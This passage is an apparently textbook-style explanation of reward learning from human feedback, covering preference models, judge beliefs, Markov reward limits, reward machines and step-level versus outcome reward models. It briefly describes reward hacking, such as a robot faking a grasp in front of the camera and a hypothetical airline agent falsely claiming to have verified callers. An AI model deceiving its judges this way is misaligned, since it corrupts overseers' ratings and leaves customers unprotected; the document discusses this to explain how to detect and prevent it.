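The formula above assumes that a judge adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to choose the clip with the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. For example, suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every move. In one clip it makes two good moves towards its destination, and in another it makes two bad moves. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but most people would choose the first clip.

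Knox and colleagues propose that judges go by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the reward an agent could expect from situation *s* if it acted as well as possible from then on. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity if it first takes action *a*. Each term in a clip's regret, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The probability of preferring one clip is the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

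Using regret instead of summed reward can change how the flight calls rank. Suppose the check is worth 2.0 and the rebooking 2.9, and C failed only because the airline had no seats left. Under summed reward, judges would prefer B to C 72% of the time. Under regret, they would prefer C to B 88% of the time, because the agent in C did everything right and the agent in B skipped the check. A and C would tie, since they differ only in luck. If 95% of judges still preferred A to C, the developer would learn that the judges were scoring results rather than decisions.

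The two models give the same answer when both runs start in the same situation, continue to the end and involve no chance. They give different answers when judges see only fragments of a task or when chance affects the result, as it does whenever an agent deals with customers.

Knox and colleagues prove a theoretical advantage for regret. If judges choose by regret, unlimited comparisons always identify a reward with the same best policies as the judges' own reward. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the optimal clips are exactly those that no other clip beats. Two rewards that produce the same choices must agree on which clips are optimal, and therefore on which actions are best in each situation.

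When judges compare outcomes by summed reward, their rankings may not show which action is best. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Judges who never make mistakes will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, and the rankings don't show whether it does. Occasional errors would help in estimating the prize, since people confuse close alternatives more often than distant ones.

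Another weakness is that adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can reverse what the agent should do when a task can finish early or late. If each step has a reward of -1, the agent should finish quickly. If the learned reward is 2 higher, each step has a reward of 1 and the agent does best by never finishing, so an airline agent trained on it would keep customers on the phone.

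These theorems describe ideal judges, so Knox and colleagues also tested real ones. They recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid, pays for each move, and gains 50 for reaching its destination or loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice people actually made. The regret model still left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

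With enough comparisons, both models produced nearly optimal behaviour in the game, but with fewer comparisons the regret model did so more often. Without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance, the summed-reward model did worse than moving at random.

The difference also affects how a developer should interpret a learned reward. Because both formulas compare sums over the steps of a clip, if judges go by regret and the developer assumes summed reward, the score the model learns for each step will tend towards the negative of that step's regret. An agent that opens the wrong reservation would lose points because the mistake wastes time, even if the airline does not care about the mistake in itself. The score mixes what judges want with their view of how to get it, so a penalty in the reward model doesn't prove that people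 object to the behaviour for its own sake.

### Changing the question

Developers can also try to make judges fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this in the same delivery game. The first showed people each clip's summed reward or its regret while they compared clips. Both displays moved their choices towards the corresponding model. The method has little practical use, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward, but the result shows that the same people with the same goals can give different answers.

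The second way was to train people to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked within the game, with ten people in each group. When people moved on to a new game with a spaceship, training in summed reward still influenced their choices, but training in regret did not. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and may have been tired. Untrained people's choices were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for change.

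The easiest way to influence people's choices was to change the question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them slightly towards regret, but the effect was not significant with nine people per group. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up shifted choices towards regret rather than summed reward. A developer therefore can't safely predict the effect of a question's wording without testing it.

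*RENEW* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from work on teaching a model how a simulated world behaves. In one imagined clip, an agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. A judge who wants the agent to reach the goal quickly may prefer that clip, but a judge asked which clip is more realistic will reject it. An airline that wants to teach good conduct should likewise ask judges which agent handled the call better and tell them whether a lucky result counts.

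### Asking for more than a choice

A comparison records which run a person judged better, but not why. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 141 papers and concluded that pairwise comparison is a very limited way for people to express what they want. Someone with a new household robot might prefer to show it where the plates go, correct its mistakes, or comment on what it is doing.

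Alternatively, a car company could ask about a single attribute, such as which of two rides was gentler, instead of which was better. It could then fit a gentleness score g(τ) to the answers with the same logistic formula. A passenger would choose a target level g*, and the car's reward would fall as the ride's gentleness moved away from that target, for instance by (g(τ) − g*)². People who disagree about how gentle a ride should be may still agree about which of two rides was gentler, so one set of comparisons could serve them all. However, the company has to think of the attribute first, and passengers who dislike something it never asked about can't adjust it.

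Another approach is to ask the judge which features of a run decided her choice. Suppose that in every pair of calls, the better agent both verifies the caller and thanks him for his patience, while the worse agent does neither. We can infer from the choices that the two features are worth 2.0 together, but the choices fit equally well whether all of that value comes from the check or all of it comes from the thanks. If the judge marks the check as her reason, that one answer resolves the ambiguity, which thousands more such comparisons could not do. This method works only as well as people know their own reasons, and they often don't, as the students in Basu and colleagues' driving study showed.

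Judges can also write down their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that critique two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually train these models on whether their verdict matches a person's, but with only two options, a model can easily be right for the wrong reason. In one example, a reward model compares two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first but praises its structure and calls both factually correct, while the human critic had found historical errors in the second. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

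Wang and colleagues therefore gave a reward model 1 point for a correct verdict and a bonus if its main criticisms matched those a person had written. A wrong verdict earned nothing, even with a good critique. Models trained this way gave better critiques and more accurate verdicts than models trained on verdicts alone. Although the bonus rewards how the model judges rather than how an agent behaves, the same training could help a reward model prefer run A because of the identity check rather than a friendly greeting that happened to go with it.

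Written critiques take more work to collect than choices, and another model has to check whether two critiques make the same point. The model Wang and colleagues used for this during training matched human labels on 86% of a test set of only 49 examples. To save labour, they trained a separate model to predict the bonus where no human critique existed, and kept updating it as the reward model changed.

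Blair et al. (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, collect critique through conversation. A language model asks a user to comment on examples of an agent's behaviour and helps her work out what she thinks. A second language model then reads the conversation and scores new runs on her behalf. In studies with 30 participants, these scores were 9% to 12% more accurate than those from a similar system without the reflective conversation. This approach may especially suit preferences about manner, because many people have no settled view of how an agent should behave until they have seen a few examples. The conversation might also influence the view they settle on.

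### False beliefs about the task

People judge a run by what they believe its actions would do. A judge who wrongly thinks the airline's phone system has already verified every caller will see no point in a second check. Her answers would then train a reward model as if she did not care about security.

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether beliefs affect feedback in this way. The 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the edges were safe. They told the others that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't check what they had been told.

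The participants chose between routes, dragged parts of a planned route to new positions, and placed obstacles to make the elf stop and replan. In all three games, those who thought the edges were dangerous favoured longer routes that avoided them. The change in belief shifted feedback by about 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). If a reward model is built on the assumption that everyone understood the ground correctly, it could treat this fear of slipping as a preference for longer routes.

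The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs didn't explain. Perhaps a five-point rating of the danger was too crude, or perhaps some participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. The two descriptions of the ground were also far more extreme than most real misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues showed that false beliefs change people's answers, but they did not train a reward model on the feedback, so they did not measure how badly an agent trained on it would behave. Still, the effect appeared in all three games, so switching from comparisons to corrections is unlikely to remove it.

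One remedy is to estimate what a person believes before inferring what she wants. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tried this in a simulated grid world with a user who misunderstood what the controls did. The paper reports that the standard method learned the wrong reward from the user's behaviour, while a method that first inferred the misunderstanding learned an accurate one. With real people, it is often impossible to tell from their choices alone whether they avoid a route because they fear it or because they dislike it. It may be simpler to explain the task properly and test the judges on it, as Knox and colleagues did.

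Training can also give judges false beliefs, because the agent earns reward for whatever looks good to them. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth. An airline agent could similarly mislead judges by writing "I have verified your identity" in the transcript without looking anything up. Judges who also see the record of the agent's database lookups can catch this.

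### Features that occur together

The check and the thank-you in the earlier example are confounded, meaning they occur together too often for their effects to be separated in the data. A reward model may credit the wrong one or split the credit. If it gives each a value of 1.0, the agent can collect half the reward by thanking callers it never verified. The reward model would still predict the judges' original choices perfectly, so the error would appear only when training produced runs with thanks and no check.

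*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links this problem to how little information each comparison provides. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found the problem in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The learned rewards were very sensitive to irrelevant features. Larger reward models were more vulnerable, probably because they can fit more accidental patterns.

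Developers can separate such a pair of features by editing transcripts to change only one of them and asking judges to compare the two versions. This works only if they suspect the right feature. Otherwise, they have to watch the agent as it learns and collect new comparisons when it starts doing something odd. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* argues that worst-case guarantees of safe behaviour are impossible in many reasonable settings for agents trained on learned rewards. A reward model's accuracy on old comparisons is weak evidence of how it will score behaviour nobody has seen yet, though this does not mean that such training usually fails.

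### Judges who disagree

If 88% of judges prefer run A, which includes an identity check, to run B, which doesn't, each judge might choose A 88% of the time, or 88% of them might always want the check and the other 12% never want it. The Bradley–Terry model learns the same value of 2.0 in either case. The difference hardly matters for an identity check, because the airline won't base its security on customers' preferences, but it matters a great deal for a taxi ride. Suppose 60% of passengers prefer a gentle ride and 40% a brisk one. The learned value of gentleness is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If nothing else in the reward offsets it, training will give everyone a gentle ride, including the 40% who prefer a brisk one.

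Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of using one reward model for everybody in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Their system summarises information about each user and takes that summary into account. This suits matters of taste, such as braking or the length of an explanation, but applying it to duties towards other people, such as the identity check, would be a mistake.

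Judges may also disagree because they interpret their instructions differently, or because they are trying to teach the system and not just report their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm they thought it should follow. If an airline's judges do this, their answers may reflect the airline's official policy better than their own taste. The airline could want that, but it should tell them whether to judge by its policy or by their taste.

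### Feedback that depends on the agent's current skill

Judges often rate an agent more strictly as it improves. Early in training, a judge may give an agent full marks just for asking for the caller's email. Later, when it always asks, she may give the same behaviour an average mark because the agent does not check the reply. A reward model trained on all her ratings is then given two different scores for the same conduct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an absolute rating usually depends on an unstated baseline, whereas a comparison makes the baseline explicit.

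People can compare only the behavior that the agent produces. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent was acting almost at random. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on and on. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the game. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent improves.

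New feedback can also displace what the reward model learned earlier. Once an airline agent always verifies callers, both transcripts in every new pair include the check, so the judges' choices no longer show how much they value it. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that it would keep up with the agent. If an airline did the same, the comparisons that taught the value of the check would eventually drop out, and the reward model might no longer penalise an agent that began to skip it. The airline can prevent this by keeping some of the old comparisons or by regularly adding runs that skip the check.

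## Which preferences about manner a reward function can express

Suppose an airline's agent sends a customer two messages, and in each it can address her by first name (*a*) or surname (*b*). The airline doesn't mind which, as long as the agent doesn't switch, so it wants the runs *aa* and *bb* to score higher than *ab* and *ba*. Whether a reward can express this preference depends on how much of the run it takes into account.

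Reinforcement learning traditionally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Researchers call the situation the state. Suppose the state is simply "a message is due", so it is the same both times, and let r(*a*) and r(*b*) be the rewards for the two actions. A run's score is the sum of its two rewards, so the airline needs both of these to hold:

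- For *aa* to beat *ab*, r(*a*) + r(*a*) > r(*a*) + r(*b*), which means r(*a*) > r(*b*).
- For *bb* to beat *ab*, r(*b*) + r(*b*) > r(*a*) + r(*b*), which means r(*b*) > r(*a*).

These contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses the preference. Using different rewards for the first and second message wouldn't help. Between them, *aa* and *bb* use each form of address once in the first message and once in the second, and so do *ab* and *ba*. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the consistent runs can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones.

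The airline could settle for rewarding surnames. That makes *bb* the best run, but it also ranks *ab* above *aa*, so an agent that mixes first names and surnames would score higher than one that always uses first names.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, and a partial ordering over runs. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set earns the highest possible expected reward and every other policy earns less. It captures an ordering if the expected rewards of the policies, or the total rewards of the runs, follow that ordering. For each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. The proof uses the reverse of the example above, in which an agent passes through two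 states and must take each of two actions exactly once.

They also found a way to test whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected reward is

Σ ρ(*s*, *a*) · r(*s*, *a*)

where ρ(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s* on average, with later steps counting for less if the designer discounts them. The formula is linear in the rewards, so each demand that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method, then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that there are none. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the list of demands. But the designer has to know how the environment works, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that suits both.

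Abel and colleagues ran the test on random tasks in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks don't reliably reflect what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often real preferences about manner would fail the test.

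A Markov reward can express some preferences about manner. In one experiment, a robot crossed a grid that contained a fire, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious, requiring the robot to choose a safe direction when next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress. Linear programming produced a Markov reward for this behaviour, and the robot quickly learned it. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. Caution near a fire is easier to express than consistency because a grader can judge each move without knowing the earlier ones.

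Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give two more examples of tasks that no Markov reward captures: "always go in the same direction", and playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Both fail because a Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then both directions are best actions everywhere, and a policy that alternates between them is also optimal. If playing all three moves equally often is optimal, each move must be a best action, so always playing rock is just as good. A record of earlier moves solves the problem for directions, but not for rock, paper and scissors.

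### Giving the reward a memory

The simplest remedy is to add history to the state. If the state records how the agent addressed the customer in its first message, the reward can be 1 when the second message matches and 0 when it doesn't. The reward is still Markov because the current state now includes the relevant history. But if the state records everything, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with ten possible actions has ten billion possible histories after ten steps, and a learner that treats each one as a separate state will rarely encounter the same state twice.

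A reward machine keeps only the part of the history that affects the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of memory states, with rules for which events move it from one state to another and what it rewards in each. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in the state "no coffee yet" and switches to "has coffee" when the robot picks some up. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. An airline could use the same design with the states "caller not verified" and "caller verified", and reward a rebooking only in the second.

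The same idea works for longer procedures. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an office task in which an agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing successive sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the right order. *RLAF* (2025) uses a similar machine in place of a human judge to rank parts of runs by how far the agent has got, and a reward model learns from the rankings.

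A finite machine can't keep an unlimited count. It can enforce "apologise at most twice", but not "send exactly as many confirmations as there were charges" if the number of charges has no limit. For most workplace rules, this limit matters less than the need for a program that detects the events they mention. A program can easily detect that a robot has reached a coffee machine, but deciding whether a caller has proved who she is may be the judgement the airline needed a grader for.

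When nobody can write down what to remember, a reward model can learn it. Reward models for simulated robots have usually scored each step by itself and added up the scores. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, added a hidden state *h*, a short list of numbers that the model updates after every step:

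h₍ₜ₊₁₎ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

R(τ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, h₍ₜ₊₁₎)

From the total scores of example runs, the model learns both what to remember (δ) and how to score each step (r).

They tested this on five tasks in which the true reward depended on the past. In one, an agent had to collect a key before entering a treasure zone, but the state included only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the scores of whole runs with a mean squared error of 7.76, while the model with memory that did best overall had an error of 0.39. In another task, a spacecraft had to spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off and hover. Of the agents trained on learned rewards, only those using that best model reliably learned to hover. They did better than agents trained with the true reward and the true hidden state, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use. Agents that received the true reward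 but had no memory did poorly, so the agent needs access to the relevant history as well as the reward.

The model also still worked when some of the scores it learned from were wrong. On most measures, at least 30% of the scores had to be wrong before it did as badly as the memoryless model trained on correct scores. But a program produced all the scores, and the researchers knew in advance that a memory of two numbers was enough for every task. A person's judgement of a long phone call may depend on much more than two numbers can record.

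### Agents whose state is the transcript

A language-model agent can have the whole transcript as its state. A reward at the end can then depend on anything that happened in the run and still be Markov. There are finitely many transcripts up to any given length, so a designer could in principle rank them all, including ties, and assign rewards in that order. A reward can therefore express any such ranking of complete runs. This removes the consistency problem, because the grader can compare the two messages and the agent can look up how it addressed the customer before.

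The designer can also spread this reward over the steps without changing how it ranks the runs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives every partial transcript a score, starting from zero, and rewards each step with the change in score. The step rewards then add up to the score of the finished transcript.

A reward for the whole run can also express caution about risk. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that, under usual discounting, no Markov reward can express this caution when it takes the form of a curve, such as a square root, applied to another reward's total. A grader that scores the whole run can take the square root of the total at the end, which makes the certain option worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7.

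Most of the preferences about manner that matter to an airline, such as the identity check, concern what happens within one run. The theorems don't rule out rewarding these in a language-model agent, but there are practical obstacles. A long transcript may not fit into the model's input, and if the software replaces its beginning with a summary that omits the first message, the agent is back in the state "a message is due".

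The transcript may also lack facts the grader needs, such as whether a deleted file has a backup. A company might want an agent to delete only files that it could restore. Like the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which Skalse and Abate discuss, this concerns what the agent could do and not only what it does. A designer who knows the system can work out which deletions are irreversible and penalise them, but no single ordinary reward expresses such an instruction in every environment.

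### Demands on the policy as a whole

Some preferences don't concern any single run. Suppose Ana and Ben are both stranded, have equal claims to the last seat on a flight, and the airline wants the agent to choose between them at random. Let R(Ana) and R(Ben) be the rewards for giving the seat to each, and let *p* be the probability that the agent chooses Ana. Its average reward is

p · R(Ana) + (1 − p) · R(Ben)

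If choosing one passenger earns a higher reward, the agent does best by always choosing that passenger. If the rewards are equal, every value of *p* is equally good, including always choosing Ana. No pair of rewards makes choosing each passenger with equal probability the only best policy, even if the grader reads the whole transcript.

Developers can avoid this problem by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy's action probabilities, which can't be determined from a single run. Alternatively, the airline could require the agent to draw a random number with a separate tool and follow the result. The transcript then shows whether the agent did both, so an ordinary reward for each run can enforce a fair lottery.

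The original consistency problem recurs between runs when similar customers should be treated alike. Suppose two customers have the same complaint, but one writes in English and the other in Spanish. The airline wants the agent to refund both or neither. If a grader scores each conversation separately, the rewards for refunding both and refunding neither add up to the same total as the rewards for the two ways of refunding only one, just as *aa* and *bb* together scored the same as *ab* and *ba*. Refunding both and refunding neither therefore can't each score higher than both ways of refunding only one.

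The airline could grade the two conversations together and reward matching decisions, which in effect makes them one longer run. The reward for each conversation would then depend partly on the other, so the agent might lose reward for a sensible decision because it made a bad one in the other conversation. If the airline can say what its refund policy should be, it is simpler to grade each conversation against that policy.

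Two mathematical results help separate these cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to runs. If there are finitely many possible runs, a reward for each run can express someone's preferences over gambles among them exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms of rational choice. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can express the preferences only if they also satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, this axiom requires that an earlier step not change how much better one continuation is than another, apart from discounting. A preference for consistent forms of address violates the fifth axiom, but adding history to the state solves the problem. A preference for a fair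 lottery violates one of the original four, which requires someone who is indifferent between Ana and Ben getting the seat to be indifferent to a coin toss between them too.

Giving both passengers a chance is a good reason to want the lottery, even if the airline doesn't care who wins. One could still conclude that the airline is irrational, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break the axioms are reasonable.

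The same limit applies to minimum frequencies. An airline might want the agent to give at least 5% of callers an extra security check, without caring whether it checks more. A reward high enough to make the check worthwhile on one call makes it worthwhile on every similar call, so the agent would check them all. Instead of a reward, the airline could use a hard constraint on the average share of callers checked.

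More expressive objectives may be hard to train on. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise in general. Skalse and Abate are more hopeful about objectives that combine several average rewards through a smooth function, because training can follow the function's gradient. An airline that needs a working agent now will usually find it easier to use a rule that a grader can check within one run.

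## Rewarding each step of a solution

When a long run gets a single grade, training makes all its actions more likely or all of them less likely, whether each one was good or bad. Grading each step separately avoids this. Researchers developed the method mainly in mathematics, where a solution is a series of written steps, a program can check the answer, and a person can check the steps.

### Two ways to label a step

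An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two predictions as

p = ORM(q, x)

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

where *q* is the problem, *x* is the whole solution and xₜ is step *t*.

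Suppose a solution has five steps, and a mistake in the fourth leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues train an outcome reward model by labeling every step with the final result, so all five steps get 0. They train a process reward model by labeling each step according to whether the solution is correct so far, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. If the mistake cancels out and the answer is right, the outcome labels all change to 1, but the process labels stay the same. A program can produce the outcome labels by comparing answers, but the process labels originally had to come from people.

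A solver that maximises the outcome score chooses the step that seems most likely to lead to the right answer, while one that maximises the process score chooses the step least likely to introduce a mistake. When a solver is stuck, a guess may be its best chance of a right answer, but restating something it already knows is the best way to avoid a mistake. OpenAI had trouble with safe steps that added little while collecting data for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. At first, labellers rated several possible next steps and the solution continued from an acceptable one, but many solutions got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that made little progress.

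### Wrong steps behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. All their solvers started from the same language model. One was given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and was trained on those with the right answer. Another was trained to imitate worked solutions that people had written. Final answers took far less work to supply than worked solutions, since each was only a few characters long.

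For the process reward model, annotators compared 1,560 solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. This produced 9,856 step labels. To make the most of a small budget, the researchers chose problems that the solver usually got wrong.

In the test, each solver wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the system picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. People then looked for wrong steps in 200 of each system's solutions that had the right answer.

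| Solver's training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
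| Worked solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained on worked solutions, but more of their right answers came from wrong steps. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the solver has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

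The paper mainly compares an error rate of 12.4%, the best result for a solver trained directly on final answers, with 3.8% for the process-based method. However, the solver with the 12.4% rate had never trained on worked solutions. A solver trained first on worked solutions and then on final answers had an error rate of 3.7%. This suggests that final answers alone are a poor way to teach sound reasoning, but not that they damage the reasoning of a solver that has already learned from good examples. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see a mistake.

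Surprisingly, the outcome reward model partly learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. The labels may also explain part of the effect. If a solution goes wrong only at the end, its correct early steps still have the outcome label 0. A model given only those steps has no error to detect, so it predicts success, which matches the process label.

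This made the outcome reward model useful for improving the reasoning too. When the solver that had seen only five worked examples trained on this model's scores instead of directly on final answers, the share of its right answers that relied on wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though no one had labelled any steps for the reward model. But Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, an agent can gain from bad conduct, for example by manipulating its users into giving it better ratings.

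They advise using outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. Outcome-based feedback suits chip layout because a chip's area and power use are easy to measure, whereas judging each design decision takes an expert. Process-based feedback suits teaching arithmetic because a pupil needs a correct explanation as well as the right answer. They add that judging actions without waiting for their results gives an agent less reason to tamper with its later ratings, an argument that also supports training by approval.

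### More labels and harder problems

In 2023, OpenAI repeated the comparison with far more human feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The solver and reward models were versions of GPT-4. Labellers knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. They rated a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but did not help, and positive if it was correct and made progress.

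The process reward model scored each solution by the probability that all its steps were correct, found by multiplying the probabilities for each step. By picking the highest-scoring solution, it solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than the outcome reward model. On recent school and competition exams that neither model had trained on, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and majority voting 61.3%.

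The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so OpenAI also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. It used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained every small reward model on the same solutions. Process labels did better at every amount of data. OpenAI's explanation is that most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so a reward model learns little from a label that marks a solution wrong without showing where the error is. OpenAI attributes the near tie in the DeepMind study to that study's small number of step labels.

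OpenAI did not train the solver with either reward model. It also graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers, so the results don't show how often those solutions contained wrong steps. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, because the researchers deliberately collected convincing solutions with wrong answers. The study is good evidence that step labels help a system find right answers, but much weaker evidence on whether they prevent bad reasoning when the answer is right.

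### Step labels that measure progress

Expert labelling is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one that can lead to the right answer. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted the right answers. The soft label for step *i* is

yᵢ = (number of continuations with the right answer) / N

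and the hard label is 1 if at least one of the *N* continuations succeeds. If two out of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The hard label is very lenient. A step from which only 20% of continuations succeed still has an 83% chance of a hard label of 1, because the chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

Training with rewards for each step, based on hard labels, raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model raised it less, to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

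*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the repeated continuations. It trains an outcome reward model, treats the score after each step as an estimate of the chance of success, and marks the first step where this estimate drops by more than a set proportion. Both methods need only problems and right answers.

But the label now measures progress towards the result. A human annotator would mark "there are 2 days in a day" as a mistake, while *Math-Shepherd* would label the step as good, since the solver has already written 12 and nearly any continuation will give that answer.

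Outside mathematics, progress and good conduct can conflict. In the earlier airline example, verifying callers lowered the success rate. Given enough continuations, the soft label would be 0.7 for the check and 0.8 for skipping it. If half the calls include a check, the estimated chance of success starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.7 when the agent asks for the caller's email. A method that looks for drops could mark the identity check as the agent's first mistake.

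Other automatic labels keep the original meaning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses a stronger language model to judge whether each step is valid, but that model is also given the right answer and may too readily accept steps that lead to it. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a reward model for proofs in ordinary language. These labels can distinguish a sound solution from an unsound one with the same answer. They do not cover preferences such as elegance, and a proof checker cannot determine whether an airline should verify its callers' identities.

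### Why rewards for progress add up to the result

Suppose the reward for each step is the change in the chance of success. Let Φ(*s*) be that chance in situation *s*. Then

rₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Σ rₜ = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_start)

Everything in between cancels, so the total depends only on where the run starts and ends. Here are three ways an airline agent might get from a 0.5 chance of success to a rebooked flight:

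| Run | Chance of success after each step | Step rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flight, rebooks | 0.5 → 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Verifies the caller, finds a flight, rebooks | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.8 → 1.0 | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
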